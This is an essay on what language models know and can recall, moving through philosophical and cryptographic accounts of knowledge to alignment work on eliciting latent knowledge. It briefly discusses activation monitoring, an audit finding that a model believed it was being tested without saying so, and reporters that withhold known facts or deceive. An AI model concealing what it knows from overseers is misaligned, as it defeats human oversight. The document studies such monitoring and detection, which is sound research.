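In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. GPT-4 answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79% of the time, but it was correct only 33% of the time when the question gave the parent and asked for the child.

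This resembles inverting a one-way function, but it takes far less work. If a model can give the venue of any band's first concert, we can find the band that started at a given club by asking about every band in turn. With 100,000 bands, that takes at most 100,000 questions, which is feasible, whereas trying every input to a one-way function is not. The search is needed only because the model stores these facts in a form that suits lookup by band. An index from clubs to bands would reduce the work to one lookup.

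In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as *recalled* only if the model usually gave the right answer to each of four questions, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 26% to 34% without written reasoning. The recall test is strict, since failing any one of the four questions counts as failing to recall the fact.

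Among encoded facts, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the original ones, which suggests that the model has stored the link between the two names but can't use it to produce the missing name. Written reasoning reduced the gap between the two directions from about 9 percentage points to 2.

### Combining two facts

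To say when the director of *Jaws* was born, a model has to find the director and then that person's birth date. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), studies since 2023 have repeatedly found models that can answer each step separately but not the combined question. Even when a model finds the intermediate name, its later layers often don't use it.

One reason is depth. In 2024 Eden Biran and colleagues copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. The model had apparently found the intermediate name only after passing the layers that could look up the second fact. (The figure is generous, because it counts a question if any one of many possible copies worked.)

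Newer experiments also point to training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) puts all the facts in the prompt, so storage can't be the problem. The prompt gives three people's birth years, states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for a birth year. Guessing gives 33.3%. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat guessing when it had to answer immediately. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. The task needs only two lookups, far below any theoretical limit on what a model can compute in one pass.

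Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether a better design would help models answer two-step questions whose intermediate name appeared in no two-step training example. Standard transformers answered almost none. They then built transformers that run the same layers twice and pass the intermediate name to the second run as if it were an input token. Two of the three versions answered almost every question when trained only on the answers. But when the training covered every token, as is normal for language models, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model could still recall both facts. Training can therefore undo a procedure the network is able to carry out. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports accuracy close to that of written reasoning on two-step questions, achieved by training a model's intermediate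 states directly.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who rely on written reasoning to see what a model has worked out will therefore see less. For this reason, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. Tools that translate activations into text are one way to do this.

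One such tool is the *natural language autoencoder*, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One model describes an activation in words, another rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. It could also reveal an intermediate name that a model has found but not written, but there is no reason to expect it to supply a result that the model never computed. Some of what a model does compute may be hard to put into words, since Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a fairly small set of representations available for report on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing (*Verbalizable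 Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

### Facts that a model recognises but rarely produces

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that show up in a model's activations but not in its answers. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a linear classifier to judge from the activations whether a proposed answer was correct. They measured knowledge by how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. Measured with the classifier's scores, knowledge was on average 40% higher than with the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

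In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 95% of such sets of 1,000, so most of these answers were probably rarer than that. Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy by 12% in relative terms. A further 40% gain was not achievable because the model never produced the right answers.

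Checking an answer is easier than finding one here, as it is for NP problems, but the search is much smaller. We could find someone's spouse by running the classifier on all 8.2 billion people. At a thousand people per second this would take 95 days, which is too long for one question, but the time grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. A single pass is enough to recognise the answer, so the failure lies in how the model gets from stored information to output.

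### What extra thinking recovers

Models can recall some facts with written reasoning that they miss when sampled repeatedly without it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, and drew up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions. Reasoning consistently raised the chance that at least one answer was right, in some cases nearly doubling it. Most of the questions needed only one fact, and the more complex ones did not benefit more.

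To find out why, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

| What comes before the answer | Correct on SimpleQA-Verified | Correct on EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

A single "Let me think." helped less than longer filler, so the amount of text matters even when it has no content. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. Over many attempts, filler never matched real reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the additional tokens let the model compute beyond the depth of a single pass. But the filler is fixed in advance, so the network can process it all in parallel, and it adds no sequential steps. It gives the model more parallel computation for searching its memory,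 while reasoning that the model writes itself can also add depth.

The content of the reasoning helps too. The model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly when its prompt included the related facts from its own earlier reasoning, with the answer removed. Listing related facts first is risky because the model may make some of them up. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every listed fact was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions account for part of that difference, but a smaller difference remains when comparing answers to the same question. A reporter that reasons its way to an answer could therefore introduce errors that were not in the predictor.

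Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a reasoning model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those it had not encoded. This fits recall better than deduction, because deduction could also recover facts that a model had not encoded. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro still failed on 11% to 12% of all facts. Some of the remaining gap comes from training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning improves how they reason for recall.

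### Questions about explicit Bayesian networks

None of these recall tasks comes close to being NP-hard. Bayesian networks would be a more direct test, because we can choose how difficult the inference is. In 2024 Aliakbar Nafar and colleagues gave language models written descriptions of networks with two to ten yes-or-no variables and asked them for probabilities. Accuracy fell as the networks grew. But ten such variables have only 1,024 possible combinations of values, which a short program can list quickly, so the errors came from how the models handled a long calculation.

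*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) prompts language models for the entries in a Bayesian network's probability tables. GPT-4o did best overall, and suppressing written reasoning made little difference. The task tests stored probabilities and doesn't require inferring causes from effects.

Larger networks are not necessarily harder either. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) tests a neural method, though not a language model, on networks of 10 to 1,000 variables. The method's average error in the probabilities rises only from 0.063 to 0.085. The error of variable elimination, using tables estimated from data, rises from 0.061 to 0.078 on the same networks. Variable elimination is an exact method and still finishes with 1,000 variables, so these networks must have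 a fairly simple structure, and the neural method's steady accuracy on them is little evidence of how it would perform on hard ones.

A better test would keep the number of variables fixed and raise the treewidth, for example by comparing the earlier chain of 900 variables with the 30 by 30 grid. If a model had stored the tables for both but answered well only on the chain, poor storage could not explain the difference. We would still have to check whether a good approximation was available for that grid before attributing the failure to hardness.

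## Does a thinker know what it cannot feasibly work out?

Suppose Maria receives a number N of about 600 digits and learns that it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. She knows the rules of arithmetic, and these rules together with N determine both primes, but no published method can find them on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. Almost anyone would say that Maria does not know the prime factors of N, yet the standard logic of knowledge implies that she does.

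### Knowing everything that follows

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed this logic in 1962. In the usual version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes, an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world the agent considers possible given its current information. For example, the three-variable SmartVault has three possible worlds. If the camera shows an empty pedestal, only one world remains, and it contains a theft, so the owner knows that there was a theft. If the camera shows a diamond, two worlds remain and only one contains a theft, so the owner doesn't know whether there was one.

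Now suppose that an agent knows A, and that B follows from A.

1. A is true in every world the agent considers possible, because the agent knows A.
2. B is true in every world where A is true, because B follows from A.
3. So B is true in every world the agent considers possible, which means that the agent knows B.

This consequence is the problem of *logical omniscience*. Truths of arithmetic don't need the first step. If p and q are the two primes, "N = p × q" is true in every possible world, so Maria knows it whatever else she has learned. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* points out that the agent's memory and reasoning time make no difference.

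Replacing knowledge with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. In standard Bayesian theory, a rational agent gives probability 1 to anything that is true in every possible world, so Maria should be certain of the factors. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz puts it, standard Bayesianism assumes that everything is instantly accessible. We make the same assumption if we say that a model knows a conditional probability as soon as its tables determine it.

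### Accessible information

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected that a logically omniscient thinker could learn nothing by reflecting on what it already knows, although such reflection is most of what philosophers do. One natural fix is to count only *accessible* information as knowledge, meaning information the thinker can produce when needed. Stalnaker found a problem with this too, which Aaronson discusses in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

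Most people can quickly answer "Is 43 × 37 equal to 1,591?", for instance by calculating (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1,600 − 9. "What are the prime factors of 1,591?" takes them longer. But both answers have the same content, that 1,591 is 43 times 37. If we set the limit on accessibility between the times the two questions take, this content is accessible through the first question but not the second, and we still can't say whether the person knows it.

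The difference is far greater for Maria. She cannot answer if someone asks her for the factors of N, but if someone shows her p and q, she can check that their product is N with about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in a fraction of a second.

Stalnaker's own solution divides a person's beliefs into fragments. Someone may believe "If it is Tuesday, the museum is closed" in one fragment and "It is Tuesday" in another, and set off for the museum anyway. This explains how people can fail to combine what they know, but not why some combinations take a moment's thought and others would take longer than the age of the universe.

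### Implicit and explicit belief

Hintikka had mentioned that the logic could also be read as describing what follows from an agent's knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself. *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) adopted this reading for *implicit* belief and defined *explicit* belief separately. The definition of explicit belief replaces possible worlds with *situations*, in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes a statement if it is true in every situation that fits the agent's beliefs.

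For example, the formula (x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) implies "x₁ or x₃", because x₁ must be true if x₂ is true, and x₃ must be true if x₂ is false. But in a situation that makes x₂ both true and false and leaves x₁ and x₃ undecided, both clauses are true while "x₁ or x₃" is not. Someone can therefore explicitly believe the formula without explicitly believing this simple consequence.

Explicit belief can be computed in polynomial time for formulas made of clauses. A person who explicitly believes such a formula, and nothing else, explicitly believes another clause only if it contains a whole clause of the formula. For example, "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" contains "x₁ or not x₂". Every clause that passes this check follows from the formula, but the check misses many other clauses that follow.

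Levesque's logic distinguishes what someone explicitly believes from what they would have to derive, but it doesn't distinguish easy derivations from infeasible ones, so it can't separate Maria's two questions. We can write the rules of multiplication as clauses about binary digits. The digits of N's smaller factor follow from these clauses and N, but only after a long derivation, so Maria doesn't explicitly believe them. If she starts with p and q, the digits of their product take only a short derivation, but she doesn't explicitly believe those either.

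### Knowledge that an agent can compute

*Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) includes the agent's own algorithm in the definition of knowledge. The agent's state consists of an algorithm A and data d. Given a statement and d, A outputs "Yes" (the agent knows the statement), "No" (the agent doesn't know it) or "?" (A cannot compute which). The agent *algorithmically knows* a statement if A outputs "Yes". Because A can make mistakes, this is strictly a kind of belief. It becomes knowledge if A is *sound*, meaning that its "Yes" and "No" answers are always right.

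The agent's state includes the algorithm because a suitable algorithm always exists, so asking only whether one exists would not tell us what the agent knows. For any yes-or-no question, either a program that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No" gives the right answer, and anybody can run both. As Halpern and colleagues argue, having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it. A program that prints p and q would factor N instantly, but Maria has no way to pick it out from all the programs that print other numbers.

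In their example from cryptography, two people receive the same encrypted message, but only one has the key. Both implicitly know what the message says, since the encrypted text and the public encryption method determine it, but only the person with the key knows it algorithmically. We can treat the key as part of the data or as part of the decryption algorithm.

The output of Maria's algorithm depends on how we ask. If we write out p and ask whether it divides N, her algorithm does one division and outputs "Yes". She therefore algorithmically knows that p divides N, although she could not have told us p. To find out whether she knows the factors in the ordinary sense, we have to ask questions that don't contain the answer. If we ask "Is the 100th digit of N's smaller prime factor a 7?", her algorithm outputs "?".

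What Maria algorithmically knows also depends on how long her algorithm may run. Halpern and colleagues require it to finish within one "round" of activity, but whoever builds the model decides how long a round is. In a long enough round, Maria could try every possible divisor, up to 10³⁰⁰ of them, and algorithmically know the factors.

*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the definition to randomised algorithms that are sometimes wrong. It treats a "Yes" as evidence, whose strength depends on how often the algorithm outputs "Yes" when the statement is true and when it is false. For example, passing the Miller–Rabin test with 20 random bases multiplies the odds that a number is prime by more than a trillion. Most people would then be satisfied that they know the number is prime, even though they have no proof.

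### Explicitness as a matter of degree

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh measures how explicit a piece of information is by the computation needed to extract it. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), he counts information as explicit in the strict sense only if the user can grasp it immediately, in a time that does not grow with the size of the representation. The numeral "5" represents the number five explicitly. "The fifth root of 3,125" represents it less explicitly, and "the 17th root of 762,939,453,125" less explicitly still.

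How explicit information is depends on who uses it. Somebody who has memorised the powers of five can read off the 17th root at once. Information in plain English isn't always explicit either. Most readers need a while to see that "Police police police police police" is a grammatical sentence about police whom other police police.

On this account, the decimal digits of N make some facts about it much more explicit than others. Maria can see at a glance whether N is odd. She can find out whether it is divisible by 3 by adding up its 600 digits. She needs a Miller–Rabin test to confirm that it is composite. The best published method for finding its factors would take very roughly 10³³ operations, or about 30 trillion years at a trillion operations per second.

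| Account | Is N = p × q? (p and q written out) | What are the prime factors of N? |
|---|---|---|
| Hintikka's logic, or implicit belief | Maria knows | Maria knows |
| Explicit belief | Not until she has derived it | Not until she has derived them |
| Algorithmic knowledge, in rounds of one second | Maria knows | Maria does not know |
| Kirsh's measure | About 90,000 steps away | About 10³³ steps away |

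If someone tells Maria p, a single division gives her q, and the last two rows then put both questions within easy reach.

### Knowledge that a program can extract

A computer that checks people's identities may need to establish that a user knows a secret without learning the secret. In the 1980s the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff suggested that a machine knows a secret if an efficient program with access to the machine, called a *knowledge extractor*, can output the secret. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) turned this idea into a precise definition.

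Claus Schnorr's identification protocol shows how extraction works. In this small example, we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Since 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so we can replace exponents with their remainders after dividing by 11. The user's secret is x = 7. The public key is y = 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128.

1. The user's machine, the *prover*, picks a random number r and sends t = 2ʳ. If r = 4, then t = 16.
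2. The computer checking the user's identity, the *verifier*, sends a random challenge c between 0 and 10.
3. The prover sends s = r + c × x, reduced to its remainder on division by 11.
4. The verifier accepts if 2ˢ and t × yᶜ leave the same remainder on division by 23.

If the challenge is 3, the prover computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends s = 3. The verifier finds that 2³ and 16 × 13³ both leave a remainder of 8, so it accepts.

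An extractor can do something that the verifier can't: it can return the prover to the moment just after it sent t, and give it a different challenge. Suppose the new challenge is 5. The prover computes 4 + 5 × 7 = 39 and sends s = 6. The extractor now has two equations with the same unknown r:

3 = r + 3x and 6 = r + 5x (up to multiples of 11).

Subtracting them gives 2x = 3. Since 2 × 7 = 14 leaves 3 on division by 11, x must be 7. In general, for answers s₁ and s₂ to challenges c₁ and c₂,

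x = (s₁ − s₂) / (c₁ − c₂),

where the division is again up to multiples of 11. Real systems use exponents of hundreds of binary digits, for which the extractor's calculation is still easy but working out x from y alone is infeasible with published methods on ordinary computers.

A single exchange doesn't reveal the secret. Anyone could fake a record of one by choosing c and s first and then calculating the t that makes the check succeed. The evidence of knowledge comes from the prover's ability to answer different challenges after committing to t.

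A cheat who guesses the challenge in advance can use the same trick to pass one time in 11. Bellare and Goldreich call this chance of passing without the secret the *knowledge error*, κ. If a prover convinces the verifier with probability a, and a is greater than κ, the extractor must find the secret in an average of at most

nᵏ / (a − κ)

steps, where n is the length of the public input and k is a constant. For a prover that always succeeds, 1/(a − κ) is 1.1. For one that succeeds 10% of the time, barely more often than a cheat, it is 110. Repeating the protocol ten times reduces the knowledge error to about 1 in 26 billion.

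Without the limit on its running time, an extractor could ignore the prover and try exponents until one produced the public key, so every prover would count as knowing every such secret. In *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, Goldreich points out that the definition limits only the average running time, and offers a stricter version with a fixed maximum. The average can be far below the maximum. An extractor that takes 1,000 steps in most runs, but a billion in one run out of a million, averages about 2,000 steps.

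The limit does not apply to the prover. Each query to the prover counts as one step for the extractor, however long the prover takes to respond. Bellare and Goldreich reject the view that it is meaningless to speak of what a machine with unlimited computing power knows. By their definition, a machine knows a secret if an extractor can get it by questioning the machine, even if the machine takes trillions of years to work out the secret before each conversation.

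If factoring is hard, Maria doesn't know the factors by this definition. Suppose an extractor could obtain them efficiently by questioning her, and an efficient program could imitate her side of the conversation. Then the extractor and the program together would be an efficient method of factoring.

A failed extraction is weaker evidence than a successful one. Bellare and Goldreich don't let the extractor see the prover's private inputs, because they want to capture the knowledge that a conversation demonstrates. If Maria had p in a notebook and never used it in the conversation, the extractor would fail even though she could look it up. A reporter that reads a predictor's internal state also has access to information that the predictor stores but doesn't use in its output, like the p in Maria's notebook.

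### Knowing how to find an answer

Aaronson argues that complexity theory already shapes how we use the word "know". In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Nobody would accept "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" as a new record, even though it also picks out exactly one number, which is certainly prime, and we can write a program guaranteed to find it.

Aaronson explains that we have an algorithm that writes out the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in time proportional to their number, but no comparably efficient algorithm that provably finds the next prime. If mathematicians proved Cramér's conjecture, which limits the gaps between primes to roughly the square of their number of digits, we could search the gap efficiently and the larger number would count as known. Even the Riemann hypothesis is known to imply only a far weaker limit.

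He suggests that much of what we call knowledge consists of having a method. Knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, means being able to answer a huge range of questions in a reasonable time. This also distinguishes Maria's two questions about N, because each belongs to an infinite family of questions, and she has a fast method for multiplying any two numbers but none for factoring.

A thinker who knows how to compute two functions efficiently presumably knows how to apply one to the result of the other. Alan Cobham showed in 1965 that she can keep combining methods in this way without coming to know how to compute everything, so logical omniscience does not return. He started with simple functions such as addition and multiplication, and allowed combinations of them and a restricted kind of repetition. The functions one can build this way are exactly those computable in polynomial time.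 Factoring is among them only if it has a polynomial-time algorithm.

A question can belong to more than one family, though. People find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, but 432,150 also belongs to the family of numbers ending in 0, which anyone can see are composite. Aaronson concludes that someone knows the answer to a question if it belongs to a family for which they have a fast method, and they recognise that it does. Even the factors of N might be easy to find. The number 1,591 is 9 less than 40², so it equals 40² − 3² = 37 × 43. If Maria's two primes share their first 150 digits, the same search for a difference of two squares would find them within two attempts, but she would still have to think of trying it.

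### Information that a limited observer can use

Claude Shannon's theory of information has its own form of omniscience. N determines its smaller prime factor, so by Shannon's measure it carries all the information about that factor, nearly 1,000 bits. Xu and colleagues changed the measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) by restricting it to what a chosen family of predictors can use. If V is the family, Z is what the predictor sees and Y is what it has to predict, the *usable information* is

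I(Z → Y) = (lowest average loss in V without Z) − (lowest average loss in V with Z),

where the loss measures, in bits, how unlikely the predictor thought the true answer was.

For example, let Z be two random bits, a and b, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Together a and b determine Y, so they carry one bit of Shannon information about it. But a predictor that can only weight and add its inputs can't do better than guessing, so none of that information is usable to it. If we also give it the product ab, it can calculate Y = a + b − 2ab, and the whole bit becomes usable. Computation can therefore increase usable information, though it can never increase Shannon information, and in this precise sense a thinker can learn from reflection alone.

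*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that usable information also depends on direction. Suppose a one-way function f turns each 128-bit number z into a different 128-bit number, and let V contain the networks of feasible size that predict one bit at a time. Such a network can compute f(z) from z, so all 128 bits are usable. If f is as hard to invert as the function in the earlier example of the vault's display, the loss in predicting z from f(z) is at least 64 bits, so at most 64 bits are usable in that direction.

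The order of prediction then matters too. Predicting z first and f(z) second takes 128 + 0 = 128 bits, while predicting f(z) first takes at least 128 + 64 = 192 bits. In Shannon's theory the two totals are always equal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* lists the loss of this additivity among the measure's limitations.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats such differences as a reason to define information relative to an observer's computing power. The observer looks for the shortest description of some data. This description consists of a model that runs within a time limit and the extra bits needed to encode the data using that model. *Epiplexity* is the information in the model. The extra bits measure what still looks random to this observer.

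Suppose a cipher stretches a fresh 128-bit key into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can try every key, and so needs little more than 128 bits to describe the result. To an efficient observer without the key, the million bits look random and contain almost no structure. The amount of structure also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a risk model that can learn a lot from the output of a financial crisis simulator. If the model is also given the simulator's code, there may be little structure left for it to learn from the output.

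These measures describe many cases drawn at random, so we can't use them to determine what Maria knows about one particular N. Once we fix N, its smaller factor is a constant, and the family of predictors will normally include one with that constant built in. That predictor is already certain of the factor, so seeing N can't reduce its uncertainty.

### Where to draw the line

The same difficulty affects any definition that relies on polynomial time. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, but because that number is fixed, complexity theory classifies the problem as easy. The theory explains why nobody knows how to play perfectly on boards of every size, but strictly speaking it doesn't explain why nobody knows how to on the ordinary board. Aaronson replies that huge constants rarely make such results irrelevant in practice, so we may rely on them until someone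 shows otherwise. That is reasonable for chess or factoring in general, but for one particular question it is safer to estimate the number of steps directly, as Kirsh's measure does.

Judging whether a thinker knows an answer by the number of steps needed to compute it still requires a cut-off, and any cut-off looks arbitrary. The cut-off may also move for reasons that have nothing to do with the thinker. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher published a 129-digit number in a magazine and challenged readers to factor it. Hundreds of volunteers with networked computers succeeded in 1994, and one modern computer can now do the job. If knowing the factors meant being able to compute them with available machines, a reader who kept the magazine would have come to know them at some point without doing anything.

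This is a good reason to name the resources whenever we attribute knowledge, for instance "within a day on this computer", but a weaker reason to give up the distinction. "Tall" has no exact boundary either, and Maria's two questions are nearly thirty powers of ten apart. Still, anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer has to choose a limit, as Abram Demski does with the level L in L-knowledge.

People also credit one another with knowledge that takes effort to produce. A man who needs ten minutes to remember a former neighbour's name knew it all along, so effort is a poor test of what someone has stored. Nor does knowing a fact always depend on having stored it. You have probably never thought about whether 83,190 is composite, but you can agree that it is as soon as someone asks. You may hesitate over 91, even if you have come across the fact that it is composite before. Aaronson gives both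 numbers as examples, and adds that a small child who has never heard of the commutative law still won't expect a stack of books to get taller when someone rearranges it.

So a thinker seems to deserve credit for knowing an answer if it has learned the answer, even if retrieving it takes a while, or if it can derive the answer with little work. The facts that language models recall only with written reasoning mostly meet the first condition, and the corrected belief about the vault's door meets the second. Maria meets neither condition for the factors of N, because she never learned them and cannot feasibly derive them.

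Having once learned something may not be enough to know it now. Suppose a woman encrypts her diary, forgets what she wrote, and then loses the key. She once knew every word, and the encrypted file still determines the text, but it would be odd to say that she knows it now. Unlike her, the man looking for his neighbour's name can find it.

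## Where have alignment researchers drawn the line, and does it matter for safety?

Alignment researchers need to distinguish facts the predictor knows from facts it doesn't so they can decide when a reporter has failed. Under ARC's conditions, a reporter that doesn't mention a theft has failed only if the predictor knew about the theft.

In March 2022 Abram Demski described three versions of what a reporter might have to reveal. They require different amounts of computation, and Demski did not formally define the one that requires the least.

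### Everything that someone could infer

The most demanding version, which Demski calls probabilistic knowledge, includes everything an ideal reasoner could infer from the predictor's activity. We start with a probability distribution over both the outside world and everything the predictor computes. We then work out the probability of everything else given the predictor's *execution trace*, a complete record of one run.

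If the predictor represents how a row of dominoes is set up, the reporter has to work out how they will fall, even if the predictor never did. It also has to decrypt any message in the trace and solve any NP-hard inference problem the trace contains. Demski doesn't mind a reporter that knows more than the predictor, since the danger is that the predictor knows things people don't. But no feasible reporter could solve all of these problems.

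Demski had reached a similar idea by adapting the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which you know something only if you would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Suppose the predictor sees the first domino fall with nothing in the way of the others. If someone held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so a test that intervenes in this way would wrongly imply that the predictor doesn't know what will happen. Demski therefore prefers to test for correlation by checking that the last domino nearly always falls when the predictor expects it to. The correlation has to hold wherever the owner relies on the reporter, not only in the training data.

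### What a short, fast program can extract

Demski's next version counts something as known if a computationally close version of the thinker could report it. Suppose a book explains SuperSort, a fictional sorting method faster than any real one. A programmer who owns the book can look up the method whenever a program has to sort something, so for practical purposes knows it. A programmer with only an encrypted copy would have to use another method.

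L-knowledge is Demski's provisional way to make this precise. We look for a program that reads the execution trace and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a screen in front of the camera. If the program has length K and running time T, the answer is known at level L when

K + log₂ T < L.

A program of length 6 that runs for 8 steps has a score of 6 + log₂ 8 = 9, so the answer is known at every level above 9. A shorter or faster program might have a lower score. One more bit of length raises the score as much as doubling the running time, because either change doubles the time it takes to try every program of that length. There are 2⁶ = 64 programs of length 6, and running each for 8 steps takes 512 = 2⁹ steps, so the score is roughly the logarithm of that total.

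The score also depends on what the program is given. Summing the primes below 100,000 takes some work, but none if we already have the sum of the primes below 99,999, because the two sums are the same. A reporter can start from whatever the predictor has already computed.

Demski also requires the program to output a flag that shows whether it can answer. The program may decline to answer, but it must be right whenever it does answer. Without the flag, it would have to be right in every situation, including those where the predictor has no relevant information, so very little would count as known. Requiring it to be right only in the current situation would be too weak, because a program that always gives the same answer could then be right by luck, as it can under algorithmic knowledge.

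Demski noticed a remaining loophole. A program can recognise one particular situation, give the right answer there, and give no answer elsewhere. A 100-bit fingerprint is enough to distinguish one video from a billion billion others, so a fairly short program could do this for any question. At high levels of L, the predictor would then count as knowing every fact about every situation. Requiring the program to answer in a reasonable share of situations would prevent this.

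The program has to be right every time it answers, so a translation that is right 95% of the time fails. This seems too strict for a predictor that relies on approximations. Demski mentions a relaxed version that would require only a certain percentage of right answers, but doesn't develop it. That version would need a further condition, because a theft has probability 0.05 in the three-variable vault, and a program that ignores the predictor and always outputs "no theft" would be right 95% of the time.

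The exact scoring formula matters a great deal for encrypted messages, although the SERI MATS participant who built on Demski's definition thought it mattered little as long as longer and slower programs scored higher. Suppose the direct translator is a million bits long and takes about 2⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion) steps. Its score is 1,000,040, so its answers count as known only if L is higher than that. A 10,000-bit program that tries all 2¹²⁸ keys of a cipher, spending about 2¹⁰ steps on each, scores only 10,138, although no computer could finish running it. If L is high enough for the translator's answers to count as known, the encrypted message therefore also counts as known, which is the kind of case Demski wanted to exclude. Separate limits on length and running time would avoid this.

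L-knowledge differs from belief too, because the program has to output the true answer rather than the predictor's. Suppose the predictor has misinterpreted a pressure sensor reading in the trace. A short program that interprets the reading correctly would output that the diamond is gone, while the predictor estimates that it is safe. A reporter that used this program would be correcting the predictor instead of translating its conclusion.

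Demski argues that a definition that includes too much is acceptable for safety. If everything the predictor really knows is also L-known, then a reporter that reveals all the L-knowledge reveals at least as much as the direct translator. Demski was not sure that this condition holds. A broader definition also requires the reporter to do more work.

### Knowing that one knows

A short, fast translation may exist but be intractable to find, as with the decryption program that contains the key. Demski hoped that a weaker requirement, "knowledge of knowledge", might also limit the computation needed for the search. Under this requirement, a fact counts only if the predictor knows that it knows it.

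A person could believe that water is made of tiny demons and still make only predictions about water that agree with ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this person would answer questions as a chemist does. In that sense the person knows chemistry, but doesn't know that they do. Demski argues that deception requires this second kind of knowledge, because a system can only deceive people if it knows that a close version of itself could tell them the truth. We might therefore be able to prevent deception without extracting everything that a short program could extract.

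Demski had no idea how to formalise this requirement. It would also protect the owner less, because a system that doesn't know what it knows could fail to mention a theft without deceiving anyone, and the owner would still have lost the diamond.

### What the predictor uses

Under ARC's informal criterion, as Christiano summarised it in a reply to Demski, a model knows the value of X when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss. The criterion doesn't depend on how easily someone could extract that value from the model.

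In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe the evidence they look for. Suppose a reporter gives the answer A when a different answer, A′, is right. Together, the following would strongly suggest that the model knew better:

- The question is clearly about something in the real world, A and A′ are very different, and people roughly understand how the thing in question affects what they observe.
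- The model understands how people talk about it, and would answer correctly in cases where people can work out the answer.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and the model gets a lower loss because of this correlation.
- On this particular input, the same feature makes the model's output fit the real world, where A′ is right, much better than it would fit a world where A was right.

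For example, suppose a thief will put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because it represents the photograph. Without the photograph, the camera would show an empty pedestal and this forecast would be badly wrong. By ARC's criterion, the predictor knows about the photograph.

Christiano and colleagues don't treat this list as a definition. A model might know something without meeting every condition, and they allow that it might meet them all without really knowing it. They wanted to find clear failures of proposed training methods, which requires only clear cases of knowledge. Christiano added that people who argue ELK is impossible often rely on cases where it is hard to say whether the model knows something.

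Christiano thought this criterion covers less than L-knowledge, because a short program might extract facts that the predictor never uses. It is less obvious that every fact the predictor uses is easy to extract. For instance, the Fermat test's result depends on whether a number is prime, but no step of the test contains the answer.

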